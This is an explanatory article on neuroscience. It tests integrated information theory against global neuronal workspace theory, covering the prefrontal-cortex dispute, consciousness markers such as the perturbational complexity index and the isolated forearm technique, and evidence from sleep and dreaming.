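# Testing integrated information theory and global workspace theory against evidence from the brain

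## What do the two theories say, and where in the brain do they disagree?

Integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) are two of the most widely discussed scientific theories of consciousness. The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced IIT in 2004. According to IIT, consciousness is a system's power to affect itself as an irreducible whole. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed GNWT in 1998, building on a psychological model by Bernard Baars. According to GNWT, a content becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex broadcasts it across the brain.

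According to GNWT, consciousness requires the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which is central to planning and control. Tononi and his colleagues expect experience to depend mainly on regions at the back of the cortex, so that a person could lose the use of the prefrontal cortex and still see, hear and feel. Neuroscientists can investigate this anatomical disagreement, and they have many cases to study, because people lose consciousness every night in dreamless sleep and some lose it in seizures, under anaesthetics or after brain injuries.

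### Correlates, conditions and consequences

Much of the relevant research looks for the neural correlates of consciousness. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, define a neural correlate as the minimal set of neuronal mechanisms that is jointly sufficient for a specific experience. The set must be minimal because a whole working brain is also sufficient for seeing a face, but knowing that explains little. The correlate of seeing a face would be a narrower set of neurons that fire whenever a person sees, imagines or dreams a face, and stay quiet otherwise. Stimulating those neurons should make the person see a face where there is none, and blocking them should stop the person from seeing faces.

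A background condition makes consciousness possible but, unlike a correlate, doesn't contribute to what the experience is like. Oxygen and glucose are uncontroversial examples, and arousal by the brainstem is probably another. Damage to the brainstem usually causes immediate coma, because its arousal systems keep the cortex excitable. But patients with a working brainstem and a severely damaged cortex typically remain in a vegetative state, with their eyes open and no purposeful behaviour, which suggests that arousal alone is not enough for consciousness. A large number of neurons is not enough either. The cerebellum has about four times as many as the cortex, yet damage to it has little effect on consciousness.

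The consequences of an experience are harder to separate from its neural correlate. Someone who sees a face also holds it in memory, thinks about it and, in most experiments, prepares to press a button to report it. A scan that compares seen with unseen faces picks up all of this together. Much of the disagreement over the prefrontal cortex is about how to classify its activity. Defenders of GNWT count it as part of the correlate, while defenders of IIT attribute it to the planning and reporting that come afterwards.

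Researchers also distinguish the state of consciousness, which is whether someone is conscious at all, from its content, which is what they are conscious of. A person in dreamless sleep differs from a waking person in state, while two waking people, one looking at a red rose and the other at a yellow sun, differ only in content. One problem with experiments on state, such as those comparing wakefulness with anaesthesia, is that arousal and attention change at the same time. Experiments on content keep the person awake throughout, but they face the problem of reports.

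The other distinction comes from the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for the person who has it. Access consciousness is the availability of that experience for reasoning, report and action. IIT is a theory of phenomenal consciousness, whereas the main recent statement of GNWT, *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), sets out to explain access. Mashour and colleagues doubt that a separate phenomenal kind is left over once access has been explained. Someone who accepts Block's distinction could therefore think GNWT is right about access and IIT is right about experience, though the two camps have mostly not reconciled the theories this way.

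### Integrated information theory

IIT starts with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain and try to work towards experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start with axioms, which are features they take to be true of every conceivable experience, and ask what a physical system would need to be like to account for them. The first axiom is that experience exists. They illustrate the other five by imagining waking from dreamless sleep to see a white wall, a bed and one's own body.

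- **Intrinsicality:** the experience exists for the person who has it.
- **Information:** it is specific. The wall is a wall, and it is white.
- **Integration:** it is a single whole. The left side of the scene does not occur as one experience and the right side as another.
- **Exclusion:** it is definite. It takes in the scene in front of the person, and neither stops at the left half nor extends to the wall behind their head.
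- **Composition:** it has structure. There is a bed and there is a body, and the body is on the bed.

In *Integrated information theory*, a broadly sympathetic critique, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) consider exclusion the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection, though they find it a reasonable assumption. Exclusion matters here because it is the axiom that gives consciousness a border in the brain.

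The next step turns each axiom into a requirement on physical systems. "Physical" has a thin meaning here: a thing exists physically if other things can make a difference to it and it can make a difference to them. An experience exists for itself, so its neural substrate (the brain structures and activity in which it consists, or on which it directly depends) must have causal power over itself. To measure that power, a theorist imagines setting the system into each of its possible states in turn and noting how probable each next state then is. The question is how far the system's present state narrows down its own next state. On the effect side, Albantakis and colleagues use this formula:

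$$ii = p(\text{next} \mid \text{now}) \times \log_2 \frac{p(\text{next} \mid \text{now})}{p(\text{next})}$$

The logarithm compares the probability of a next state, given the present one, with its chance probability, which is its average probability across all the states the system could have started from. The factor in front lowers the score when the system's influence is spread over many possible outcomes. A matching formula measures how strongly the present state indicates a particular previous state.

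For example, two switches, A and B, might each copy the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. By chance, that outcome would have a probability of one in four, so the formula gives 1 × log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

So far the number measures causal power, but the axiom of integration also requires that this power belong to the system as a whole. To test this, the theorist cuts the system into parts, replaces the influence across the cut with random noise, and measures how much is lost. Cutting A's influence on B makes B's two possible next states equally likely, a loss of 1 bit. Cutting B's influence on A also loses 1 bit, and cutting both loses 2. Every cut loses something, so the pair is irreducible. In general, the theorist searches for the cut that makes the least difference, and the loss from that cut is the system's integrated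 information, or phi.

Now suppose that A still drives B but B has no influence on A. Cutting only the influence of B on A changes nothing, so the loss at the system's weakest point is zero, and phi is zero. The same is true of any purely feedforward system, however large. Its later stages have no influence on its earlier ones, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. According to IIT, such a system is not conscious as a whole, whatever it computes, because consciousness requires feedback loops.

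Loops are everywhere in the cortex, so many overlapping sets of neurons will have some phi. Exclusion selects the set with the highest phi and rules out every set that overlaps with it. Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three units in which a certain pair has a phi of 0.17, one member of the pair alone has 0.06, and all three units together have 0.13. The pair is therefore the substrate. The third unit is in causal contact with the pair but is excluded, because including it would make the whole less unified.

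For the winning set, the theorist then works out which of its parts constrain which others, and how those constraints overlap. IIT identifies the experience with the resulting structure. How the structure is arranged fixes what the experience is like, and its total integrated information fixes how much experience there is. (The formalism writes that total with a capital Greek letter and the earlier score, which picks out the winning set, with a small one. Both go by the name phi.)

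No one can calculate phi for a brain, and the first obstacle is the size of the task. If each neuron is either on or off, ten neurons have 1,024 joint states and three hundred have about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The calculation requires transition probabilities for all of these states, then a search through the possible ways to cut the system into parts.

Nobody has computed phi for any real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it is not even well defined for a brain. The calculation requires the probability of the next state given only the present state. At the levels of description that neuroscientists normally use, a brain's next state also depends on its earlier history, and the theory doesn't specify how to calculate phi in that case. The calculation also assumes that all states are equally likely to begin with, which makes no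 sense for a quantity such as a neuron's voltage that varies continuously without a sharp upper or lower limit.

Researchers instead compute stand-ins for phi. The best known is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how complex the cortex's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. Barrett and colleagues call such measures proxies rather than approximations, much as gross domestic product is a proxy for a country's standard of living. An approximation has some bound on how far off it can be, and there is no such bound for PCI as a measure of phi. Because researchers have only proxies, a success for PCI gives IIT limited support, and nobody has found the seat of consciousness in the brain by calculating phi.

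### Global neuronal workspace theory

GNWT begins with the observation that the brain does a great deal without awareness. Separate groups of neurons recognise faces, judge distances and prepare movements in parallel. Baars proposed in 1988 that such specialised processors work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it reaches all of them at once through a shared workspace. In a lecture on the current model, Dehaene (2026) describes the workspace as taking in the output of only one coalition of processors at a time, so contents have to compete for entry.

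Dehaene and Changeux turned global workspace theory into a claim about neurons. They proposed that, alongside the brain's specialised processors, a widely distributed population of excitatory neurons with long axons connects distant cortical areas in both directions. A stimulus first sends a wave of activity up through the sensory areas. If the wave is weak, or if the workspace is busy with something else, the wave dies away and the person doesn't see the stimulus. If it is strong enough, the higher areas send back signals that amplify their own input, and this feedback builds until activity across the network sustains itself.

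This sudden, self-sustaining rise is called ignition. It is all or nothing, in that the workspace neurons that code for the winning content switch on together while inhibition silences the rest. According to Mashour and colleagues, brain activity on seen and unseen trials diverges around 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. Until then, the brain can process the stimulus just as well on trials where the person doesn't end up seeing it.

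A 2018 experiment on macaques illustrates what global workspace theory calls ignition. The researchers showed the animals faint visual targets while recording from two visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys reported a target by looking towards it, and looked towards a fixed default location if they saw nothing. Missed targets often produced strong early responses in the visual areas, but only reported targets produced strong, lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex. This activity also appeared when a monkey reported a target that was not there.

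The false alarms are the most informative result because they show prefrontal activity following what the monkey thought it saw rather than what was on the screen. But the monkeys had to choose an eye movement on every trial, including the false alarms, so the activity could reflect that choice rather than the experience of seeing.

After ignition, the content is broadcast, which makes it available to memory, speech, planning and the other processors. Under GNWT, being conscious of the content consists in this availability. Under IIT, by contrast, an experience is "a structure, not a 'message' to be broadcast", as Melloni and colleagues put it. A structure of the right kind would therefore be conscious under IIT even if no other part of the brain ever used it.

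### From each theory to a place in the brain

Neither theory mentions the front or the back of the brain in its central claim. Each needs a further argument to get there.

IIT argues from the experience of space. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) observe that a visual scene seems to lie on an extended canvas made up of countless spots, large and small, which overlap, merge and contain one another. They find the same arrangement in the causal structure of a grid in which each unit exchanges signals with its neighbours.

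Dividing any patch of adjoining units in the grid cuts connections and loses information about what the patch will do next, so the patch counts as a whole and adds an element to the structure. Two separate patches can be separated from each other without cutting connections or losing information, so together they add nothing beyond what each adds alone. The elements of the structure are therefore exactly the connected patches, which overlap and contain one another just as the spots on the canvas do.

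The visual, auditory and touch areas of the cortex are wired this way. Neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the visual field or on the skin, and they are densely connected to one another. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, call the wiring "lattice-like". They report that proponents infer that it probably produces maximal irreducibility, so the substrate of consciousness should lie mainly in posterior cortex. This region, called the posterior hot zone, includes temporal, parietal and occipital cortex. Melloni and colleagues add that these grids of neurons are stacked in a pyramid, with higher areas drawing on those below.

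This argument gives a good reason to think that posterior cortex has high phi, but it doesn't rule out the prefrontal cortex. For that, adding prefrontal neurons would have to lower phi, as adding the third unit did in the toy network. That may well be so, but nobody can check it by calculation. Melloni and colleagues call the claim about location an "auxiliary prediction" of IIT, and they say that the substrate lies primarily, and possibly not exclusively, at the back.

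Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, also argue for the back of the cortex, using evidence from patients and brain imaging. This evidence supports the claim independently of the grid argument. But insofar as clinical findings helped proponents settle on the hot zone, those findings cannot also count as successful predictions.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also used grids to challenge IIT, pointing out in 2014 that a grid of idle logic gates can have arbitrarily high phi if it is large enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would experience only an empty, unchanging expanse, so its high phi need not mean a rich mental life. This makes the result easier to accept, but IIT still implies that the grid is conscious.

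According to integrated information theory, neurons that are silent but able to fire still contribute to the structure of experience, so experience should depend on wiring as well as activity. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment to test whether differences in connectivity distort perceived space even where there is no neural activity.

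In GNWT, broadcasting requires neurons that reach far across the cortex and receive signals back, so the workspace should be where such neurons are most common. Mashour and colleagues give the prefrontal cortex a key role because it has a greater density of them. Consistent with this, fibre-tracing studies in monkeys show a core of closely interconnected areas, mostly prefrontal and parietal, through which signals pass between the other regions. In a simulation that used the traced wiring of the macaque brain, only a strong enough visual signal reached the prefrontal cortex, and ignition of a network that included parietal cortex followed.

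The workspace includes posterior parietal cortex and, depending on the content, high-level sensory areas, all of which lie within the hot zone. Both theories predict activity there during conscious perception, so it would be a mistake to describe the dispute as front against back. Melloni and colleagues accordingly identify the prefrontal cortex as a main point of disagreement. It was also a central target of a later experiment in which both camps took part, published in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

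The strength of GNWT's claim about the prefrontal cortex varies between papers. In the protocol of Melloni and colleagues, activation of a network of frontal and parietal areas accompanies every conscious experience. Mashour and colleagues call the prefrontal cortex an important hub, but deny that it is the "exclusive territory" of conscious access and allow that hubs in temporal and cingulate cortex may be equally important. A reader could take this second version to mean that the other hubs might keep working if the prefrontal cortex failed, which is much harder to infer from the first.

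Gibbons and colleagues plan to test directly whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary for conscious perception, by silencing its neurons in mice and electrically stimulating it in macaques. They will then train a classifier to tell from brain activity what the animal is seeing. GNWT passes if the intervention changes how well the classifier does on posterior parietal activity in macaques, and makes it do worse in mice. IIT passes if the classifier still beats chance on activity from parietal and sensory areas. Both theories could pass, because interfering with the prefrontal cortex might degrade the signal at the back of the brain without abolishing it. A failure might count against a theory's core, or only against its account of how the brain implements that core.

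The two theories' predictions are even closer for changes of state. Mashour and colleagues accept that the broad effects of anaesthetics on feedback within the cortex fit both theories. Like Barrett and colleagues, they also consider the PCI results compatible with GNWT. The table lists each theory's predictions for the four kinds of evidence. The IIT column relies on the rule that consciousness fades when the substrate loses integration (its parts stop working as a whole) or differentiation (its range of possible states shrinks). The GNWT entry for seizures applies Mashour and colleagues' general rule that consciousness fails when something disrupts the cortical hubs or the reverberation between them.

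| Condition | On IIT | On GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Dreamless sleep: posterior cortex loses integration or differentiation. Dreaming: posterior cortex supports experience, even if the prefrontal cortex is quiet. | Dreamless sleep: sounds still get early processing, but ignition fails. Dreaming: workspace areas, including prefrontal ones, take part. |
| Seizures | Consciousness fades if activity becomes too uniform, however strong it is. | Consciousness fades if the seizure disrupts workspace hubs or the loops between them. |
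| Anaesthesia | Consciousness fades when posterior cortex loses integration or differentiation. | Consciousness fades when frontal and parietal areas disconnect and feedback from the front weakens. |
| Frontal damage | Experience continues. Planning, control and report suffer. | Stimuli need to be stronger to reach consciousness. Complete loss is likely only after the most severe damage to both sides. |

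## How can researchers tell whether an unresponsive person is conscious?

To test the predictions in the table, researchers have to know when a person is conscious, and someone who is asleep, having a seizure or under anaesthesia usually can't tell them. They need another sign of consciousness, which should not depend on either theory. If they used activity in the prefrontal cortex as their sign, for example, they could never identify a conscious person whose prefrontal cortex was inactive, and GNWT would pass every test.

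### Unresponsive, disconnected and unconscious

The review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* distinguishes three properties. Consciousness is subjective experience of any kind, connectedness is experience of the surroundings, and responsiveness is behaviour in reply to them. Doctors have long conflated these properties by treating unresponsive patients as unconscious.

A dreamer is conscious but disconnected, because they have experiences but not of their surroundings. A patient who wakes during surgery but can't move because of a muscle relaxant is conscious and connected but unresponsive. A person is unconscious only if they have no experience at all, as in dreamless sleep.

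A patient's failure to respond is weak evidence of unconsciousness because responding takes more than being conscious. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a patient who obeys a command must perceive it, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working pathway from brain to muscle. An observer at the bedside can't tell which of these has failed.

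Suppose volunteers stop answering to their names under a drug, and a scan shows that the prefrontal cortex has become inactive. The result fits GNWT's prediction if the volunteers are unconscious, but it is evidence against GNWT if they are dreaming, because they are then having experiences without prefrontal activity.

In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 healthy men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. They also woke and interviewed 37 men who were in non-rapid eye movement (non-REM) sleep. Most of the unresponsive men described experiences from just before they were woken, so a study that labelled them all unconscious would have been wrong about most of them.

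### Reports on waking

The oldest sign of consciousness still in use is a person's own report. In sleep studies, a researcher wakes the sleeper and immediately asks what was going through their mind. The answer goes into one of three categories: an experience the person can describe, an experience whose content they can't recall (which dream researchers call a "white dream"), or no experience.

White dreams show that a sleeper can forget the content of an experience within moments and remember only having had one. Presumably some sleepers forget even that, and report no experience. Anaesthetics make forgetting more likely, and the review *General Anesthesia* warns that questioning patients after recovery therefore misses many experiences.

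Some people can't give an interview. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports interviews with 18 of 20 volunteers who had become unresponsive on one drug, but only 11 of 30 on another and none on ketamine. The volunteers who were interviewed may not have been typical of the rest.

People can also report experiences they didn't have while unresponsive, either because waking up created the experience or because they invented something to fill a gap. *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) describes a 1937 experiment in which the turn of a doorknob woke a sleeper, who then reported that someone had made a noise like a train. The noise came from the awakening, so the sleeper can't have been dreaming of it beforehand. The experimenters attributed the dream to a minute of lighter sleep between the sound and the interview.

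Stucky reviewed 69 awakening studies and found that people recalled fewer experiences when an alarm woke them than when someone called their name. The alarm goes off after the experience it is supposed to sample, so it can't have affected whether the person had one. Either alarms erase memories or a friendly voice encourages people to come up with them. People also recalled more at home than in the laboratory, and recall varied between people in ways that age and sex didn't explain.

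A detailed report given seconds after waking is fairly good evidence that the person had been conscious, but an answer of "nothing" is weaker evidence that they hadn't been. This difference affects most research on sleep and anaesthesia, because comparing conscious and unconscious brains requires identifying both.

### Obeying a command

The isolated forearm technique tests for consciousness during surgery instead of afterwards. Before giving the muscle relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to stop blood from carrying the drug into the forearm. The drug paralyses the rest of the body, but the hand still works, so the anaesthetist asks the patient to squeeze with it.

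In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, Sanders and colleagues (2017) tried this with 260 adults at six sites, shortly after a breathing tube was inserted. Twelve patients (4.6%) squeezed, and five of them squeezed again to indicate pain. Lennertz and colleagues (2023) ran a multicentre study of younger adults, who seemed to be at higher risk. Of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, 37 (11%) responded. The rate was 13% among women and 6% among men.

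None of the 253 patients whom Sanders and colleagues questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) reports that no one in the later study remembered the commands either. Interviews after surgery would therefore have missed all of these cases.

Other studies have found much higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point while being anaesthetised or during the operation. The two multicentre studies covered only the short period after intubation, and Sanders and colleagues call their own figure conservative.

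A squeeze could be a reflex set off by a voice, so Lennertz and colleagues also read their patients a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense. This is some evidence that patients understood what they heard, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and more than half of the responders fit neither pattern.

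The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit points out a puzzling difference between two groups of lightly anaesthetised patients. Patients with an isolated forearm obey commands but rarely move of their own accord, even while the surgeon is cutting. Patients under similarly light anaesthesia without a muscle relaxant often move spontaneously, but Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, found no published case of one obeying a command, and none did so in two trials with a total of 300 patients.

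Pandit proposes that paralysis itself rouses the brain, because the cortex becomes more active when it registers that an instruction to move has produced no movement. If this is right, the technique partly creates the state it detects, and the response rates are weak evidence about patients who aren't paralysed. Pandit also doesn't treat the squeeze as proof of consciousness, though others may find it hard to explain a second squeeze to report pain any other way.

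The technique detects only connected consciousness, so a patient who doesn't squeeze may still be dreaming. It also doesn't work for people whose brain injuries prevent them from moving either hand. For them, researchers can use a brain scanner to look for signs that they are following instructions. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. Imagining tennis activated a region involved in planning movement, and imagining the house activated regions involved in finding one's way, as they did in healthy volunteers.

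A positive result of this kind is hard to explain away, because the patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the imagining. For the same reason, a negative result is only weak evidence that the patient is unconscious, since they might be deaf, unable to follow speech or too tired to concentrate. Command-following tests are also poorly suited to detecting the people who most interest defenders of IIT, those who have experiences but have lost the ability to plan and report.

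### The perturbational complexity index

A better sign of consciousness in an unresponsive person would require no understanding, memory or movement. Casali and colleagues (2013) proposed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) for this purpose in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They reasoned that each experience is both unified and highly specific, so a conscious brain should respond to a disturbance as a connected whole, with its parts behaving differently.

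1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse through the skull, which stimulates a small patch of cortex. The researchers repeat the pulse, typically 150 to 250 times.
2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response (EEG). The researchers average across the pulses and keep the first 300 milliseconds.
3. A model of the head estimates which places in the cortex produced the voltages on the scalp.
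4. A statistical test picks out the places and moments at which the response rises above chance. The researchers enter these as 1s in a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and put 0s everywhere else.
5. A Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the kind of method that shrinks computer files, counts how many distinct phrases are necessary to describe the grid.
6. The researchers adjust the count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s in it.

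The fifth step is easiest to follow with short strings. The algorithm reads from left to right and ends a phrase as soon as the phrase is something it could not have copied from earlier in the string. In 01010101, the first 0 is new and so is the first 1. After that the string only repeats itself, so a single phrase covers the rest:

0 | 1 | 010101

That makes three phrases. The string 01101000 is just as long but has less repetition. After 0 and 1, the algorithm can copy a 1 but not 10, so 10 becomes the third phrase. It can then copy 10 but not 100, which becomes the fourth, and the last 0 is left over:

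0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0

That makes five. The final step turns the number of phrases, *c*, into the PCI:

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c \, \log_2 L}{L \, H}, \qquad H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here *L* is the number of entries in the grid and *p* is the proportion of 1s. *H* is largest when 1s and 0s are equally common and falls towards zero as one of them takes over. Dividing by it makes the score depend on the pattern of activity more than on the amount. A very long random sequence scores about 1. (The formula only behaves properly for long sequences. The two toy strings come out at 1.13 and 1.96.)

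Casali and colleagues illustrate the measure with one volunteer. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off a varied chain of activity across many areas, with a PCI of 0.51. In deep non-REM sleep, a pulse of the same strength produced a brief, local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep spread across the cortex, but many regions switched on together for a few hundred milliseconds, and the PCI was only 0.23. That last response would have scored highly on a measure of how far activity spreads.

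The full dataset contained 208 recordings from 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with brain injuries.

| Group | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in deep sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious (some non-reflex behaviour, such as following an object with the eyes) | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
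| Recently emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in (aware, but able to communicate only with the eyes) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

No recording from a supposedly unconscious person exceeded 0.31, and none from a conscious person fell that low. But Casali and colleagues labelled healthy volunteers unconscious if they were in deep sleep or didn't respond under anaesthesia, and some of those volunteers may have been dreaming.

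Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, validated the perturbational complexity index (PCI) on people who could say whether they had been conscious. The 150 subjects were healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients able to communicate, and the conscious states included some in which people were disconnected from their surroundings. A PCI cut-off of 0.31 correctly separated conscious from unconscious states in every subject. They chose the cut-off to fit these same people, which explains some of the perfect accuracy. Still, if many of the reports had been false, no cut-off could have matched them so well unless the PCI was wrong in the same cases.

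In a more demanding test on new patients, the PCI exceeded the cut-off in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%). *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, an independent replication, found a similar result, with 11 of 12 above the cut-off. No other sign in this section detects consciousness as reliably in people who can't report it. However, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that the PCI requires at least 60 electrodes and complex statistics, which could keep it out of routine clinical use.

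### Why the PCI does not decide between the theories

Tononi co-wrote the PCI paper, and the idea that consciousness needs both unity and variety comes partly from his work. But the success of the PCI is not necessarily a success for IIT, because the PCI is only a proxy for phi. A purely feedforward network has a phi of zero, yet in principle it could give a long and varied response to a pulse and score well on the PCI.

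GNWT leads to the same prediction for a different reason. If consciousness depends on long-distance loops that link specialised areas, a pulse to a conscious brain should set off activity that travels, returns and differs from area to area. Without working loops, the activity should die out or become uniform. Casali and colleagues cite Dehaene and Changeux, as well as Tononi, for the premise that conscious experience depends on specialised areas interacting as a whole.

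The PCI also doesn't separate the roles of the front and back of the cortex. Casali and colleagues stimulated occipital, parietal, motor, premotor and frontal sites in awake volunteers, and the choice of site made no significant difference to the score. Because the score compresses activity from the entire cortex into a single number, it can't show which regions have to take part in the complex response, which researchers would need to know to test the theories against each other.

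The timing doesn't help either. The scores of conscious and unconscious people begin to diverge about 100 milliseconds after the pulse, which is earlier than ignition would occur under GNWT. But the two times aren't directly comparable, because the coil stimulates the cortex itself, while the stimulus that leads to ignition must first pass through the senses.

Supporters of both theories expect conscious people to have a high PCI, so both can accept it as a sign of consciousness in experiments about something else.

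### From clear cases to unclear ones

Researchers calibrate a marker such as the PCI on people whose state they think they know. They find the cutoff that best separates the conscious from the unconscious, then apply it to people whose state they don't know. This works only if the marker has the same relationship to consciousness in both groups, and nobody can check whether it does in the unclear cases.

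Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, show how calibration can go badly wrong. They analysed recordings from six volunteers who agreed to be completely paralysed while wide awake and later also received a sedative. Using one measure, the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the unstimulated EEG, they trained a classifier on the usual comparison of normal wakefulness with sedation, and it separated the two almost perfectly. When they then gave it five-second segments recorded while the volunteers were awake but paralysed, it classified every segment as unaware.

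The explanation seems to be that muscles in the head and face add irregular high-frequency activity to the EEG, which paralysis removes. Average complexity fell from 0.84 in normal wakefulness to 0.62 in awake paralysis, close to the 0.55 of sedation. Complexity had largely reflected muscle activity, which accompanied awareness in all the clear cases. The power of alpha waves, a slower rhythm, did much better, classifying 93% of the paralysed segments correctly. Halder and colleagues don't recommend relying on it, because different anaesthetics affect alpha waves differently.

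Commercial monitors can fail in the same way. Pandit cites volunteers who were paralysed but awake, and whose readings on one common monitor fell as low as 44. Guidance treats a reading of 55 to 60 as a sign that anaesthesia is deep enough for surgery.

Halder and colleagues think the PCI is probably less vulnerable, although they didn't test it. Averaging over many pulses removes most of the activity that the pulses didn't cause, including muscle noise. So the failure of unstimulated EEG complexity shouldn't count directly against the PCI, even though both measures use Lempel-Ziv compression.

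Unstimulated complexity has another problem, which muscle noise may not explain. It falls steadily from wakefulness to deep sleep and rises again in REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid. But two studies reviewed in *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* (Ibáñez-Molina, Iglesias-Parro and colleagues, 2026) found no difference in complexity between people who reported dreams when woken from non-REM sleep and those who didn't. A third study found no difference under propofol sedation. In the first sleep study, complexity at the back of the head was higher when dreams were more perceptual and less thought-like, but the same researchers failed to replicate this.

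Perhaps complexity depends on how deeply people are asleep and has little to do with experience. Or perhaps some of the people who reported no dream had forgotten one, which would make any real difference harder to detect. The studies can't separate these explanations, because researchers can check the complexity measure only against what people report.

Comparing dreams with dreamless periods within non-REM sleep is a stricter test than comparing sleep with wakefulness, because arousal changes much less. Bertoni, Ricci and colleagues (2026) calibrated a new marker this way in *Multisensory integration in peripersonal space indexes consciousness states*. They combined touches on the body with sounds near it or far away, and measured how the sound's distance changed the brain's response. Distance had a larger effect before people reported dreaming than before they reported no experience. The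 effect was about the same for remembered dreams as for white dreams, which people know they had but can't recall, as expected if the marker tracks experience and not memory.

The researchers then tested the marker on 72 patients with brain injuries. It correlated modestly with the patients' behaviour (0.35) and somewhat better with their recovery by the time they left hospital (0.43). This makes it useful to doctors, but a less damaged brain is likely to recover better whether or not the patient is conscious now.

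A conscious patient with brain damage could also get a low PCI score, because a pulse aimed at injured tissue may produce little or no response. Researchers reduce this risk by avoiding visible lesions, stimulating several sites and using the highest score. High scores in apparently unconscious patients are harder to interpret. In Casarotto and colleagues' study, 9 of 43 vegetative patients had high scores, as did 4 of 11 in the replication. These patients may have experiences they can't express, or the cut-off may not be valid for brains like theirs.

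Casali and colleagues suggested measuring the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in patients who appear vegetative but whose brains respond consistently to spoken instructions. If these patients scored high, a high score would be stronger evidence of consciousness in patients whose brains don't respond to instructions, because the two tests can fail for different reasons. A patient who can't understand speech can still have a high PCI, and an error in the PCI cut-off wouldn't change how a patient's brain responds to a request to imagine playing tennis.

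## What do dreaming and dreamless sleep show?

Researchers can wake sleepers and ask what they were experiencing. According to *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025), people report a dream after about 85% of awakenings from REM sleep and 40 to 60% of awakenings from non-REM sleep. "Dream" here covers any experience during sleep, including a single image or thought. The same person in the same stage of sleep is therefore sometimes dreaming and sometimes not, and comparing the two keeps arousal roughly constant. The sleeper also has no task and takes in little through the senses, so the comparison excludes most brain activity involved in processing stimuli and preparing responses.

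IIT predicts that dreaming depends on the state of the posterior hot zone, even when the prefrontal cortex is quiet, whereas GNWT predicts some prefrontal activity in every dream.

### Why the sleeping cortex stops passing signals on

Massimini and colleagues (2005), in *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, sent magnetic pulses into the premotor cortex, towards the back of the frontal lobe. When people were awake, the pulse produced a local response after about 15 milliseconds, followed by waves that travelled to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep the local response was stronger, but it quickly died out and didn't spread to those areas.

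This seems to happen because neurons in non-REM sleep keep falling silent. They alternate between up states, when they can fire, and down states, when they can't, and the EEG shows this alternation as slow waves. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* attributes the down states partly to the brainstem's arousal systems, which influence the cortex less during sleep. This strengthens the potassium currents that build up as a neuron fires and push it into silence, so an input tends to silence the neurons it has just excited.

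A down state lasts only a fraction of a second, but that is long enough to end the cortex's response to a stimulus. *Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep* reports recordings made inside the skull while the cortex was stimulated directly. After the silence of the down state, activity returns to roughly waking levels, but its timing no longer depends on the stimulation.

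Both theories can explain why this would end consciousness, since a cortex in this state can't act as a whole or broadcast a signal. In REM sleep, when people usually dream, the response to a pulse spreads further than in early non-REM sleep but less far than in wakefulness, according to *Global field synchronization reveals rapid eye movement sleep as most synchronized brain*. This pattern also fits both theories. But comparisons between stages of sleep, like those between sleep and wakefulness, don't hold arousal constant.

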